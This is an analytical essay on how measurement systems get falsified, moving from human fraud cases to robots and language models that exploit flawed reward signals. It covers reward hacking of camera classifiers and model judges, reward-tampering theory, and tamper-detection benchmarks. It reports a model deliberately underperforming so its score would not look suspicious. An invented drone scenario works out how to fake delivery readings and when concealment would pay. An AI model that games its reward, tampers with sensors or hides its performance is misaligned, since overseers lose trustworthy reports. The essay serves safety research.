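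This is some of the most direct evidence of how common exploitable flaws are in a real measurement system. A single kind of test in one area could be cheated in at least five ways, and none required much technical skill, except perhaps building the imitation computer. But nobody knows how long the firms searched for these methods. The test was also weak because the party running it had a reason to falsify it, so the number can't be applied to measurement in general.

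### The cases compared

| Case | Stage of the measurement chain | Cost to the falsifier | Duration | What exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanctioned tankers | Transmitted record | Unknown, probably low | Short periods near ports | Impossible tracks that other ships didn't share |
| Xi'an | Air on its way to the sensor | Yarn, a key and a password | Less than 3 weeks | Low readings, confirmed by nearby stations |
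| Linfen | Air monitoring equipment at six stations | 3,000 yuan a month in promised pay | About a year | Abnormal data, then an inspection |
| Volkswagen | The thing measured, since the car changed its behavior | Software development | About 7 model years before the first notice | Measurements on the road |
| Ride-hailing drivers | Processing on the phone | $600 plus $300 a month for Screwber | Nearly 6 years | Not public |
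| Datong inspection firms | Several, from the vehicle to the stored data | A jar of hot water or an imitation computer | Up to about half a year | Identical codes and video recordings |

These falsifiers all had access to the equipment, so they could use yarn, hot water or a software setting, and none used ultrasound, lasers or computed patterns. Measures against outside attackers, such as authenticated satellite signals, would not have stopped any of them.

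In cases where the method of exposure is known, the falsification was usually exposed by information the falsifier could not reach or had not thought to control. The national center had readings from other stations, and the road researchers brought their own analyzers. The Datong firms could have varied the codes, but apparently did not expect anyone to compare them across cars. The Xi'an defendants tried to remove a second source of evidence by deleting surveillance footage, but the readings from other stations remained.

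### The cases nobody has found

Apart from some of the tankers, everyone in the table got caught, and people who get caught are a poor sample of people who cheat. Suppose each falsifier has the same chance p of exposure in any one year. After T years, the share exposed is

1 − (1 − p)^T

If p is 10%, about 41% are exposed after five years, which leaves one or two unknown cases for every known one. If p is 2%, about 10% are exposed, which leaves about nine unknown cases for every known one. The number of known cases can't be used to determine which value of p is right.

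The known cases of falsification may also be cruder than most. The Xi'an station stood out because its reading fell by 41% in three hours while readings at other stations rose. A filter that removed a steady 10% of the particles would have caused no such drop, and the lower readings might have been mistaken for an ordinary difference between neighborhoods.

Searches that don't begin with a suspicion give a less biased estimate of how common falsification is. Raymaker and colleagues examined ships worldwide, but could detect only large, crude falsifications. Thompson and colleagues chose three cars by their exhaust-treatment technology. Two had cheating software, but the same company made both, so the study found one dishonest manufacturer in a tiny sample. The penalty decisions from Datong don't show how many firms the inspectors visited and found honest.

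The true frequency of self-spoofing is therefore uncertain, and probably higher than the record suggests. Undetected cases could only add to the evidence that falsification is possible and often cheap.

### Whether penalties keep most operators honest

It is also possible that few cases are known because few people cheat. A falsifier who cares only about money will cheat if the gain exceeds the expected penalty. If g is the gain, F the penalty and p the chance of having to pay it, cheating pays when

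g > pF

Volkswagen's criminal and civil penalties of $4.3 billion come to about $7,300 for each of the 590,000 cars. If, for illustration, cheating had saved $300 a car, this penalty would have deterred a company that put its chance of being caught above about 4%. A large penalty can therefore keep firms honest even where detection is unlikely, provided they expect the penalty.

The Xi'an and Linfen convictions do not show how common the falsification of air-monitoring data was. The ministry was responsible for more than 1,300 stations in early 2018, according to Caixin Global, and the convictions involved seven of them, or about 0.5%. That share could be low because falsification was rare, or because it was much more common and detection was poor.

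Penalties did not deter everyone. The tampering in Linfen continued for nine months after the Xi'an verdict, even though the authorities had already detained someone there for interfering with monitoring. In January 2018 Caixin Global reported another case, involving a water truck in the city of Xinyu. The driver lost his job, and officials received warnings and demerit points. The ministry admitted that repeated tampering reflected a lack of effective punishment.

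Jiaxu, the Datong firm that used the jar of hot water, had been exposed in the 2024 investigation of imitation computers. The vehicle it tested with the jar in 2026 provided no data from an on-board computer, so the check that exposed the firm in 2024 would not have worked. This may be a coincidence, or the firm may have adapted to the check. China's top court had called for heavy penalties for such offenses in July 2025, according to China Daily's *Courts tighten grip on vehicle emissions cheats* (2025).

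Penalties probably work better against schemes that need many people. The scheme in Linfen led to 16 convictions, and any participant could have talked to the police. Using a jar of hot water to falsify a reading takes one employee a few minutes. Regulators could estimate how many operators are honest by inspecting stations and firms at random and without warning, and could publish how many they found honest as well as how many they punished.

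## Learning systems that earn reward from a false reading

The officials behind the Linfen scheme wanted better figures and paid people to produce them. A robot that learns by trial and error can earn reward for false successes without intending to, because training strengthens whatever behavior came before a high score. Researchers have seen this in simulators and on physical robots, mostly where the scoring software counted failures as successes.

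### Reward for what the camera shows

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward, a number that rates the result. It then adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that it takes well-rewarded actions more often. The designer cares about the true state s, such as whether a drawer is open, and wants a high R(s). But the software that computes the reward usually has only an observation o, such as a camera image, which the measurement chain produces from s. Training therefore raises R(o), the reward computed from that observation.

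In a simple version of the training rule, the policy's tendency to take an action changes like this:

change ∝ R(o) − average R(o)

The rule doesn't include the state s, so if an action leads to an image that scores above average, training makes that action more likely whether or not the drawer opened.

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) found that false positives, which reward a failure, harm learning far more than false negatives, which withhold reward from a success. An agent that misses the reward for some successes can still learn from the others, but a false positive gives it a wrong goal, which may be easier to reach than the right one.

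Even a good detector can produce mostly false positives early in training. Suppose an untrained robot succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and the detector wrongly accepts one failure in 100. About ten failures and one success will then earn the reward.

An action can raise R(o) without producing the wanted state in three ways:

- **Viewpoint:** the agent reaches a position from which a failure looks like a success.
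- **Detector error:** the image shows the failure clearly enough, but the software that scores it gets it wrong.
- **Tampering:** the agent alters the sensor, the record or the program that computes the reward.

### The simulated hand that seemed to grasp

The best-known example of the viewpoint problem comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people judged a simulated robot's behavior from video clips. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but instead it held its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the video.

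*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the training method in full. People watch pairs of short clips of the robot and choose the better one. A program fits a reward function to their choices, and the robot learns from that function. People see very little of the robot's behavior. To teach a simulated figure a backflip, an evaluator gave about 900 judgments in less than an hour, while the figure accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

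A single camera loses depth. It places a point that is X to the side, Y up and Z away at the image position

(fX / Z, fY / Z)

where f is a constant of the lens. Halving X, Y and Z together leaves the position unchanged, so a hand halfway between the camera and an object can appear to close around it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which fixed this particular problem. The post doesn't say how often the false grasp occurred.

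This happened in a simulator but didn't depend on a simulator bug. A real camera loses depth in the same way, so a physical arm could in principle earn reward by the same trick. A second camera to one side would make the trick harder, since the hand would have to look right from both angles.

### Early success classifiers on a physical arm

Judging clips by hand is slow, so roboticists often train a classifier to recognize success in camera images and use its output as the reward. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, gives a common form of this reward as log p, where p is the classifier's estimated probability of success. It also notes that a policy trained to raise p may find states that fool the classifier. A search for an adversarial patch similarly finds images that fool a classifier.

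Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this on a real Sawyer arm in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. With a classifier that stayed fixed during training, it failed all ten trials of each task.

They then made two changes. The first was a 2018 method called VICE, which adds the states the robot visits to the classifier's training data as examples of failure. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and visited states, and a given image makes up a share a of the former and b of the latter, the best possible classifier gives it a success probability of

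p = a / (a + b)

A false success doesn't appear among the success examples, so its score falls to zero. A real success keeps a positive score, which approaches one half as the robot's images come to match the examples.

The second change was to ask a person about the images that the classifier rated most likely to be successes, since any false positives must be among them. This took 25 to 75 questions per task. VICE alone had success rates of 0%, 100% and 60% on the mug, cloth and book tasks. With the questions added, the arm succeeded in every trial of all three after one to four hours of practice on each.

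The fixed classifier's 0% success rate is limited evidence of exploitation, because Singh and colleagues do not report how often the arm earned a false reward. In one of their simulated tasks, opening a cabinet door, training with a correct reward given only on success also failed in nearly every run. Some of the real arm's failures may therefore have come from too little guidance rather than a false goal.

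Treating everything the robot does as failure can mislabel its successes. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, point out that related methods can learn to tell the agent's behavior from an expert's by trivial differences, and then give low reward whatever the agent does. They propose treating the agent's states as unlabeled, because they may include successes as well as failures.

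### The same problem in recent work

More recent robot studies still find that a detector's offline test score poorly predicts its performance during learning. According to *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a classifier with up to 95% precision offline can make many false positives and false negatives once the robot is learning. The robot's behavior keeps changing, so it reaches states that the test set didn't contain. The remedy in that study is to retrain the classifier whenever someone corrects a label.

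*PAKT* (2026) trains the classifier beforehand on about 3,000 images of failure and 1,500 of success per task. The failures deliberately include near misses, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted or is touching the wrong slot. *ConRFT* (2025) warns that a robot might learn to hold its arm in a position that triggers a false positive, but does not report that this happened.

Training a classifier for every task takes a lot of work, so many groups now show a vision-language model a video of the robot's attempt and use the model's estimate of progress as the reward. During 2026, researchers repeatedly found errors in one such model and proposed a better one, and then others found errors in the new model.

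*RoboReward* (2026) examined Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained partly on robot data. The model gave five out of five to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and two out of five to one that had opened a drawer as instructed. The study introduced its own reward model, also called RoboReward.

Two months later, in *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used RoboReward to train a physical Franka arm to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. RoboReward reported 51 successes during training, but 45 were false. It often gave the maximum score when the arm had moved some other object. Their own model, Robometer, reported 18 successes, all real.

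In about 40 minutes of practice, the arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. Each was tested in 20 trials, with 11 successes for RoboReward and 17 for Robometer, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Training with RoboReward helped even though 88% of the successes it reported were false, perhaps because its scores for partial progress were still somewhat useful.

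In a longer task, the arm had to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid. Before training, it tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often scored this as a success. After training with RoboReward, the arm often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. After training with Robometer, its success rate was 70%.

The problem is worse when a robot starts from random movements, because it has no useful learned behavior to fall back on. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained policies from scratch on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot, using only a model's scores as reward. The policies reached a 50% success rate on seven tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, and on five with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In most of the failures, the policies scored high but rarely completed the task, though stronger models have since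 replaced both judges.

Schroeder and colleagues found three recurring errors:

- The judge missed brief events.
- It misread objects that were partly out of view.
- It gave credit for a hand that was near or lined up with its target but had not finished the task.

The researchers' own judge, trained on unsuccessful attempts as well as expert demonstrations, reached 50% on 24 tasks. Its failures more often came from scores that were too flat or noisy to learn from. When the researchers trained a version only on expert demonstrations, exploitation increased substantially.

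*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case in a nut-assembly task. The policy's predicted reward kept rising during training, but the policy never completed the assembly.

### How false successes grow alongside real ones

These failures can become more common even as the success rate rises, which makes them harder to notice. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in another 14.1% it pulled the upper drawer further open instead. Training with Robometer as the reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of the true state raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

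The explanation is short. The training method looks for high reward but penalizes departures from the initial policy. In the ideal case, the new share of an outcome c is

new share of c = old share of c × (average of e^(kr) over c) / (average of e^(kr) over all attempts)

where r is the reward and k is the strength of training. When k is small, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. A false success doesn't have to outscore a real one, only the typical failure.

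Robometer's average score was 0.64 for real successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together. If we make the rough assumption that every attempt scores the average for its kind, and set k = 2, the formula predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures. The measured figures after training were about 27% and 25%.

Robometer nevertheless looked accurate in the usual test. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. Most failures were easy to recognize because little happened in them. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

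Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row:

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (initial policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True state from the simulator | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The gap in wrong-drawer failures between policies rewarded by Robometer and those rewarded from the true state was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25. The policies were trained only in simulation, so the test shows that the behavior carries over to hardware, not that it arose there. Robometer made the same mistake with real video, giving the initial policy's wrong-drawer trials an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all of that policy's trials.

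The corrected images in the last row work as a remedy in simulation. After each attempt, the software returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the scene again and uses Robometer to score the new images. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then gets no credit for it. Nobody can rearrange a real room this way before the camera records it, so the remedy helps physical robots mainly by improving their training in simulation.

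Before training, designers can also run the initial policy, label its attempts and check whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could displace. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run takes 5,040. The check was right in all nine studies where the group tried it, and in seven the group made the prediction beforehand. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, it predicted that training with Robometer would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often, and the rate of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements it predicted no increase, and the wrong stacks disappeared.

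The check covers only failures that someone has thought to label. It also starts from what the initial policy does. The drawer robot opened the wrong drawer on one in seven attempts before any reward was involved, and training made that mistake more common.

### Tampering in theory

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze when an agent would have a reason to tamper with its reward. They distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent rewarded for keeping a room at 20 degrees could tamper with the function by rewriting the program that compares the temperature with the target, or with the input by warming the thermometer.

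Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. If an agent can change its reward function in a way that gives it more reward, doing so may become an instrumental goal, one worth pursuing for the sake of something else. They describe design principles that together remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering.

An agent that scores every plan with its current reward function gains nothing by rewriting that function, because it also uses the current function to score the plan to rewrite it. If it scores plans by the predicted state of the room instead of the predicted thermometer reading, it also gains nothing by warming the thermometer. But this second remedy needs a trustworthy estimate of the room's state, which the designer lacked in the first place. An agent that learns purely by trial and error has no such estimate, and training strengthens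 whatever behavior raised the reward it received.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the missing estimate as a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their thought experiment, an AI protects a diamond by controlling a vault full of sensors and machinery. A model predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a planning program picks the sequence whose predicted images look best.

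Suppose one plan keeps a diamond safe 90% of the time, and another lets a thief take it but puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, so that the camera shows a diamond 99% of the time. A planner that judges plans only by the predicted camera images chooses the second. To predict those images, though, its model must in some sense represent the fact that someone has blocked the camera. The problem is how to train the model to report this.

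Rewarding correct answers isn't enough to make a model report what it has worked out, because a model that predicts what a person watching the cameras would conclude gives the same answers in every case that people can check. The two models' answers differ only when the camera footage is misleading, and nobody can supply the right answer in those cases.

The Alignment Research Center, where the thought experiment originated, later proposed examining how the model arrives at its prediction. A diamond that stays in place and a tampered camera produce the same picture for different reasons. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* discusses whether software could detect this difference inside the model. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the center expects trouble if tampering with sensors is easier than achieving the goal.

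### Benchmarks for detecting tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) made the thought experiment testable with four text datasets. Each item describes some actions and comes with several measurements of the outcome. In a trusted set, the measurements are always right. In an untrusted set, some items are "fake positives", in which every measurement indicates success but the outcome is a failure. A detector may train on the measurements from both sets but is never given the true outcomes for the untrusted one.

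In the diamond collection, each item is a short program. A vault starts with a diamond inside, and lines of code then protect or rob the vault. The measurements check the greatest shine and hardness in the vault and a text description of its contents. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains, and other code has fixed the shine and description at the values a diamond would give.

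| Collection | Question | Measurements | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness, description | Four techniques beat the simple ones |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story make its target profit? | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | Best technique well below the ceiling |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a given condition? | Three features that the condition would add | Some improvement, well below the ceiling |
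| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Test results | Simple techniques did best |

The score is the chance that a detector rates a random real success above a random fake one, and the ceiling is the score of a detector trained on the true outcomes. For the diamond collection, the four techniques score well below the ceiling according to the paper's main text, but close to it according to the summary.

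One of the more successful techniques learns from items in which the measurements disagree, because disagreement often means that someone tampered with only some of them. These disagreements become rarer as tampering improves. If each attempt targets three measurements and falsifies each one independently half the time, 75% of attempts leave a disagreement and 12.5% falsify all three. If the success rate for each measurement is 95%, only 14% of attempts leave a disagreement and 86% falsify all three.

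Roger and colleagues wrote the discrepancies into the data rather than training an AI to tamper, and their datasets involve no physical sensors. A critic of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the work, objected that for most important tasks nobody can build measurements robust and redundant enough for the approach to work.

Later results are also mixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) looked for unusual internal activity in language models that had been given known quirks. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think the approach may be good enough for low-stakes uses.

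### Stumbling on a false success and planning one

Trial and error can only strengthen behavior that has already occurred. In one drawer training run of 5,040 attempts, an accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt would have a more than 99% chance of happening at least once, but a one-in-a-million accident would have only a 0.5% chance. Pulling the wrong drawer is a common accident, but recording a camera's images and playing them back takes many correct steps in a row. A robot moving at random would almost never complete them unless each step raised the reward a little.

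An agent that can plan can work out from general knowledge, rather than discover by accident, that its reward depends on a reading and that a certain action would change that reading. To do this, it has to represent how it is judged, and there is evidence that some language models do.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The reward came from a grader, an automated process that scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that tries to score well with it behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained copies of the model on invented documents. Some described a grader that rewards finishing the task and others described one that rewards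 honesty, and in each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

| Stage of training | Promise broken, grader said to reward finishing | Promise broken, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

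Late in training, the model's behavior depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. Its tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 other coding evaluations, though the strength of that tendency varied between them. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

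These models based their choices on how they would be scored, which a drawer-opening policy cannot do. But they had no safety training, the beliefs came from documents written for the experiment, and breaking a promise is different from falsifying a measurement. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case closer to falsification, though entirely in software, from Anthropic's published safety documentation for Claude Mythos. The model obtained the correct answers without authorization, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

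No deployed physical AI system is publicly known to have deliberately falsified a sensor. The robots in these experiments exploited errors in how software judged their images. None of the studies reports a robot altering its camera or the program that computed its reward. The robots had little to gain from tampering, since opening the wrong drawer already earned nearly as much reward as opening the right one.

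## Could an AI agent falsify its own success signal? The argument by premises

The argument that AI agents in ordinary use would come to falsify their own success readings has five premises:

1. The agent's reward depends on readings, not on the true state.
2. Some inputs to the measurement chain produce a success reading without success.
3. The agent can bring about such inputs.
4. Doing so costs the agent less than the task.
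5. The falsification goes unnoticed long enough to pay.

Therefore, optimization on the readings favors falsification.

The last four premises have to be true of the same trick. Suppose a system has 100 flaws that can produce a false success. The agent can trigger 30% of them, 20% of those take less effort than the task, and 10% of that remainder escape notice. That leaves 100 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6 usable tricks on average. But the agent needs only one, because it can repeat it.

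### False success readings

The first premise seems to leave out people, since a customer whose package never came can complain whatever the sensors reported. But complaints come late and only from some customers, so they are a poor training signal. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 verifiers, its word for the people, rules and models that score what robots do. Verifiers that gave cheap, fast and frequent scores were generally less trustworthy. Training tends to rely on these verifiers because it needs thousands of scores.

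A better reason to doubt the premise is that many agents stop learning before deployment, so readings from the field don't change their behavior. The pressure remains only if the operator continues training the agent or selects whichever version of the software reports the best figures.

The second premise doesn't require an attacker. On December 16, 2024, two Amazon delivery drones flying in light rain over a test range in Oregon "erroneously determined they had touched down", according to US accident investigators quoted by DroneDJ (2025). Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that the drones were 217 and 183 feet up when they cut power to their propellers. A software update had made their lidars more likely to give false readings in rain.

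The previous model also had two metal switches on its underside. A person familiar with the design told reporters that this model confirmed a landing if two of its three sensors agreed. Amazon called it irresponsible to assume that the switches would have prevented the crashes.

The two crashes happened four minutes apart, so an accidental false success can be repeatable. This one destroyed both drones, so an agent rewarded for each delivery would not have benefited from it.

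Deliberate attacks often do much worse on commercial products than in the laboratory. Stickers computed to hide traffic signs worked in only 6.67% of combinations on commercial cars. If most published flaws fail on real products, the second premise may apply to few of them. But a low average success rate gives little protection when something is searching for the attacks that work. Wan and colleagues point out that a verifier's mistakes average out when it ranks a fixed set of recordings. When it supplies the reward, one rare region of wrong scores can make it unusable, because training moves the robot toward that region.

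Such regions aren't always rare. One success test that Luo and colleagues examined accepted 89% of simulated attempts that opened the wrong drawer and only 73% of those that opened the right one. The test was part of research software, and a company that has tested its product for years may have removed the worst mistakes.

### What an agent can do with its own body

One objection to the third premise is that specialists built most of the published attacks, using transmitters, lasers or loudspeakers that a working robot doesn't carry. This is largely right, and it means that much of the research on sensor security doesn't show what an agent could do. But the objection doesn't apply to the simplest tricks.

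In *When AIs Start Hacking*, the security writer Schneier (2021) mentions a robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to learn not to bump into things. It learned to drive backward instead, because it had no sensors on its back to register the bumps. The story is a hobbyist's anecdote without published data, but the trick is plausible and requires only that the robot can drive backward.

Hard or fast movement can also make a sensor misread. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated robot with a sensor fault modeled on real failures in legged robots. When the robot moves fast and hits the ground hard, the fault adds to its reward. The researchers wrote the fault into the simulation. They note that random movements are unlikely to meet both conditions at once, so a robot that only explores at random might never find the fault.

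Everitt and colleagues see no principled reason why a future system designed to maximize reward couldn't work out how to tamper with its reward signal, since people can easily see how doing so would raise the reward. They expect the incentive to tamper to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on it.

Agents also differ in their access to sensors. A robot carries its sensors and chooses where to point them, how hard to shake them and what to hold in front of them. A software agent that runs a building's heating can't put a thermometer in hot water unless it uses a robot or pays or persuades a person to do it. But it may have permission to write to the file that stores the temperatures, in which case it can falsify a reading with a single command.

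### An invented case: the delivery drone

Imagine a drone that receives a reward when three readings all indicate a delivery: a GPS fix at the customer's address, a photograph of the package on the doorstep, and a weight reading from the drone's hook showing that the load is gone.

| Reading | What the drone could do with its own body | What would take outside equipment or access |
| --- | --- | --- |
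| Weight | Drop the package anywhere, rest it on a roof, or dive briefly | Nothing more needed |
| Photograph | Hover so that the hanging package seems to stand on the step | A printed picture, or access to the stored images |
| Position | Very little, short of flying to the address | A transmitter of counterfeit signals, or access to the software that reports the fix |

The weight reading is the easiest to falsify. If the package has mass m and the drone accelerates downward at a, the hook carries a force of

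m(g − a)

where g is 9.8 m/s². At a downward acceleration of 3 m/s², a 2-kilogram package registers as 1.4 kilograms, and in free fall it registers as almost nothing. One second of free fall costs the drone about 5 meters of height. A sensor that averaged its readings over ten seconds would defeat the dive, but not a package left on a roof.

The photograph is less straightforward because a single camera does not capture depth. This is how a simulated hand once seemed to grasp an object when it was only hovering in front of it. Similarly, a package hanging well above the doorstep could appear to be resting on it, though its shadow and apparent size might show that it was not.

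The drone can hardly falsify its position by moving. Reflections between tall buildings can shift a GPS fix by tens of meters, which might put the drone at a neighbor's house but not across town. The easiest way to get the right fix is to fly to the address, so the position requirement still allows a false delivery but makes it nearly as much work as a real one.

All of this assumes that the drone can't edit its own report. If its software can change the three values before sending them, the drone can falsify all of them equally easily without taking off. Comparing the readings with one another wouldn't help, since no method is guaranteed to correct false readings once half of them are false.

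### When falsifying would pay

Let a successful delivery earn a reward of 10, let each attempt cost 4, and let 95% of attempts succeed. Honest work then brings

0.95 × 10 − 4 = 5.5

Suppose falsifying costs 1 and goes unnoticed with probability q. If someone notices, the drone gets no reward and loses 50. On average it brings

10q − 50(1 − q) − 1 = 60q − 51

This exceeds 5.5 only if q is above about 94%. With no penalty, the formula is 10q − 1, and falsifying is the better choice if q is above 65%.

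Those figures deduct only 1 for a false delivery. If the drone still has to fly to the address, the deduction might be 3.5. The figures also assume that the drone delivers reliably. If only 30% of honest attempts succeeded, each would lose 1 on average, and the drone would do better to stay on the ground and earn nothing. A false delivery would then be the best option if it earned more than zero on average.

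| Situation | Concealment needed with no penalty | Concealment needed with a loss of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falsifying costs 1, honest success rate 95% | 65% | 94% |
| Falsifying costs 3.5, honest success rate 95% | 90% | 98% |
| Falsifying costs 1, honest success rate 30% | 10% | 85% |

The incentive to falsify is therefore strongest where the agent is worst at the task. It also depends on how many readings the agent must falsify. If each of the three false readings independently has a 90% chance of escaping notice, the chance that all three do is about 73%. In the first situation, that chance would be high enough to make falsification worthwhile without a penalty, but not with one.

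If the penalty is large, the drone's operator can inspect only a small share of deliveries after the fact. The operator has to catch about 6% of false deliveries to keep concealment below 94%. Visiting one address in ten and recognizing 60% of the false deliveries there would be just enough. Without a penalty, the operator would have to catch more than a third.

However, a penalty works only if it reaches the agent. A company can read about a fine and change its plans, and an agent that can plan might do the same. A program that learns only by trial and error responds to a loss only if someone enters it as a negative reward for the attempt that caused it. If the operator discovers the missing packages after a month and switches the drone off, training has already strengthened the trick thousands of times. The operator can still restore last month's version of the software, which nobody can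 do with a dishonest contractor.

Penalties can also select for concealment. Suppose the drone has two tricks, each of which subtracts 1 from its reward, and the first goes unnoticed 90% of the time and the second 97%. Without a penalty, their expected rewards are 8.0 and 8.7, so training favors the second only slightly. If the drone loses 50 when a trick is noticed, the expected rewards fall to 3.0 and 7.2. The first trick is then worse than honest work, but the second is still better.

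The known cases of falsification by people and firms can't supply a realistic value of q for a drone, because nobody knows how many falsifiers were never caught.

### Do simulator exploits carry over?

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) makes the best-known case that programs can exploit designers' false assumptions in the real world as well as in simulators. The DeepMind article draws on about 60 examples of programs that met the literal specification of a task without achieving its purpose. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The real world has no simulator bugs, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem was the designers' false assumption about the simulator's physics, and that designers of real systems make false assumptions too. For instance, a system for directing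 traffic might rest on the unstated assumption that the road network's software has no security holes.

They add that an agent acting in the real world, unlike one in a sealed simulator, might be able to reach its reward function, which is stored on some computer.

In another of their examples, an agent that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. It didn't need a bug to do this, and a physical arm with the same reward could do it on a real table.

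The sliding robot is different because it did cover the distance inside the simulator. The reading was accurate, and the error was in the simulated physics. That kind of error can't occur outside a simulator, though measurements there can still be wrong. A count of simulator bugs is therefore a poor guide to the number of flaws in physical measurement, although both let an agent earn reward without doing what the designer wanted.

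Errors in physics simulators are fairly easy to find. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) tested four simulation engines, including ones from Google and NVIDIA. One check relies on the fact that in a predictable system without friction, under fixed forces, two different starting states can't lead to the same final state. Of 80,000 test inputs, 5,932 (7.4%) gave wrong results. The search favored inputs that seemed likely to fail, and many failures probably had the same cause. A wrong result also doesn't necessarily give an agent a way to earn reward.

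Simulators make such errors easy to exploit because resets take almost no effort and a trick that works once can be repeated exactly. Physical trials are slower. For *GroundedDream* (2026), an operator put the objects back and reset the robot's arms before each of 600 trials. Policies succeeded in 31% of real trials before training in a learned simulator, 39% after training in it with uncorrected physics, and 51% after training with corrected physics. The simulator's errors evidently reduced the improvement, but training in the uncorrected version still helped.

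Noise and wear also make a physical trick less reliable. If the drone's trick works 80% of the time and goes unnoticed in 80% of those cases, it earns the reward in 64% of attempts, just short of the 65% it needs when there is no penalty. A failed attempt may also damage the drone, making the trick less worthwhile.

A large fleet weakens the argument from few trials. If 1,000 drones each make 50 deliveries a day, an accident that happens once in a million deliveries will occur about every 20 days. If the drones all learn from shared experience, one accidental false success could affect them all.

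In 2021, Schneier gave a different reason for doubting that exploits will carry over soon. Before a program can hack a system, someone has to state the system's rules, goal and feedback in a form the computer can use. Games and simulators are already specified this way, but most of the world is ambiguous, which he calls a near-term defense. Language models that act on ordinary written instructions have since weakened that defense. He also thought that highly formal systems such as tax codes would be vulnerable before long. A delivery reward based on three numerical conditions is formal in the same way, even though the street where the delivery takes place is not.

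In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system has to prove reliable in less important work before companies trust it with important work, and that one that takes its instructions too literally would fail early. This is a good reason to expect companies to notice crude tricks, such as dropping packages in the nearest hedge. It is less convincing for tricks that fool the readings used in the early trials, since a system that falsifies those readings will look reliable, much as Volkswagen's cars passed their certification tests for years.

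Flaws can also occur in many more places in the physical world than in a simulator. A simulator is one body of code, so its developers can fix a bug for every user at once. A vehicle inspection involves probes, software, staff and a private firm, and inspectors in one Chinese city and its surroundings found at least five ways to fake an inspection. But when more people are involved, more of them might notice the fraud.

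### Why a list of attacks doesn't measure density

Published attacks can't establish whether the density of exploitable flaws is as high in the real world as in a simulator. Density here means how many workable ways to fake success a system offers for a given search effort. Researchers publish the attacks that work and seldom report the searches that found nothing. They also return to targets they know to be weak, as lidar researchers did with one early Velodyne model. And hundreds of attacks may exploit a single flaw, such as the lack of authentication in civil GPS.

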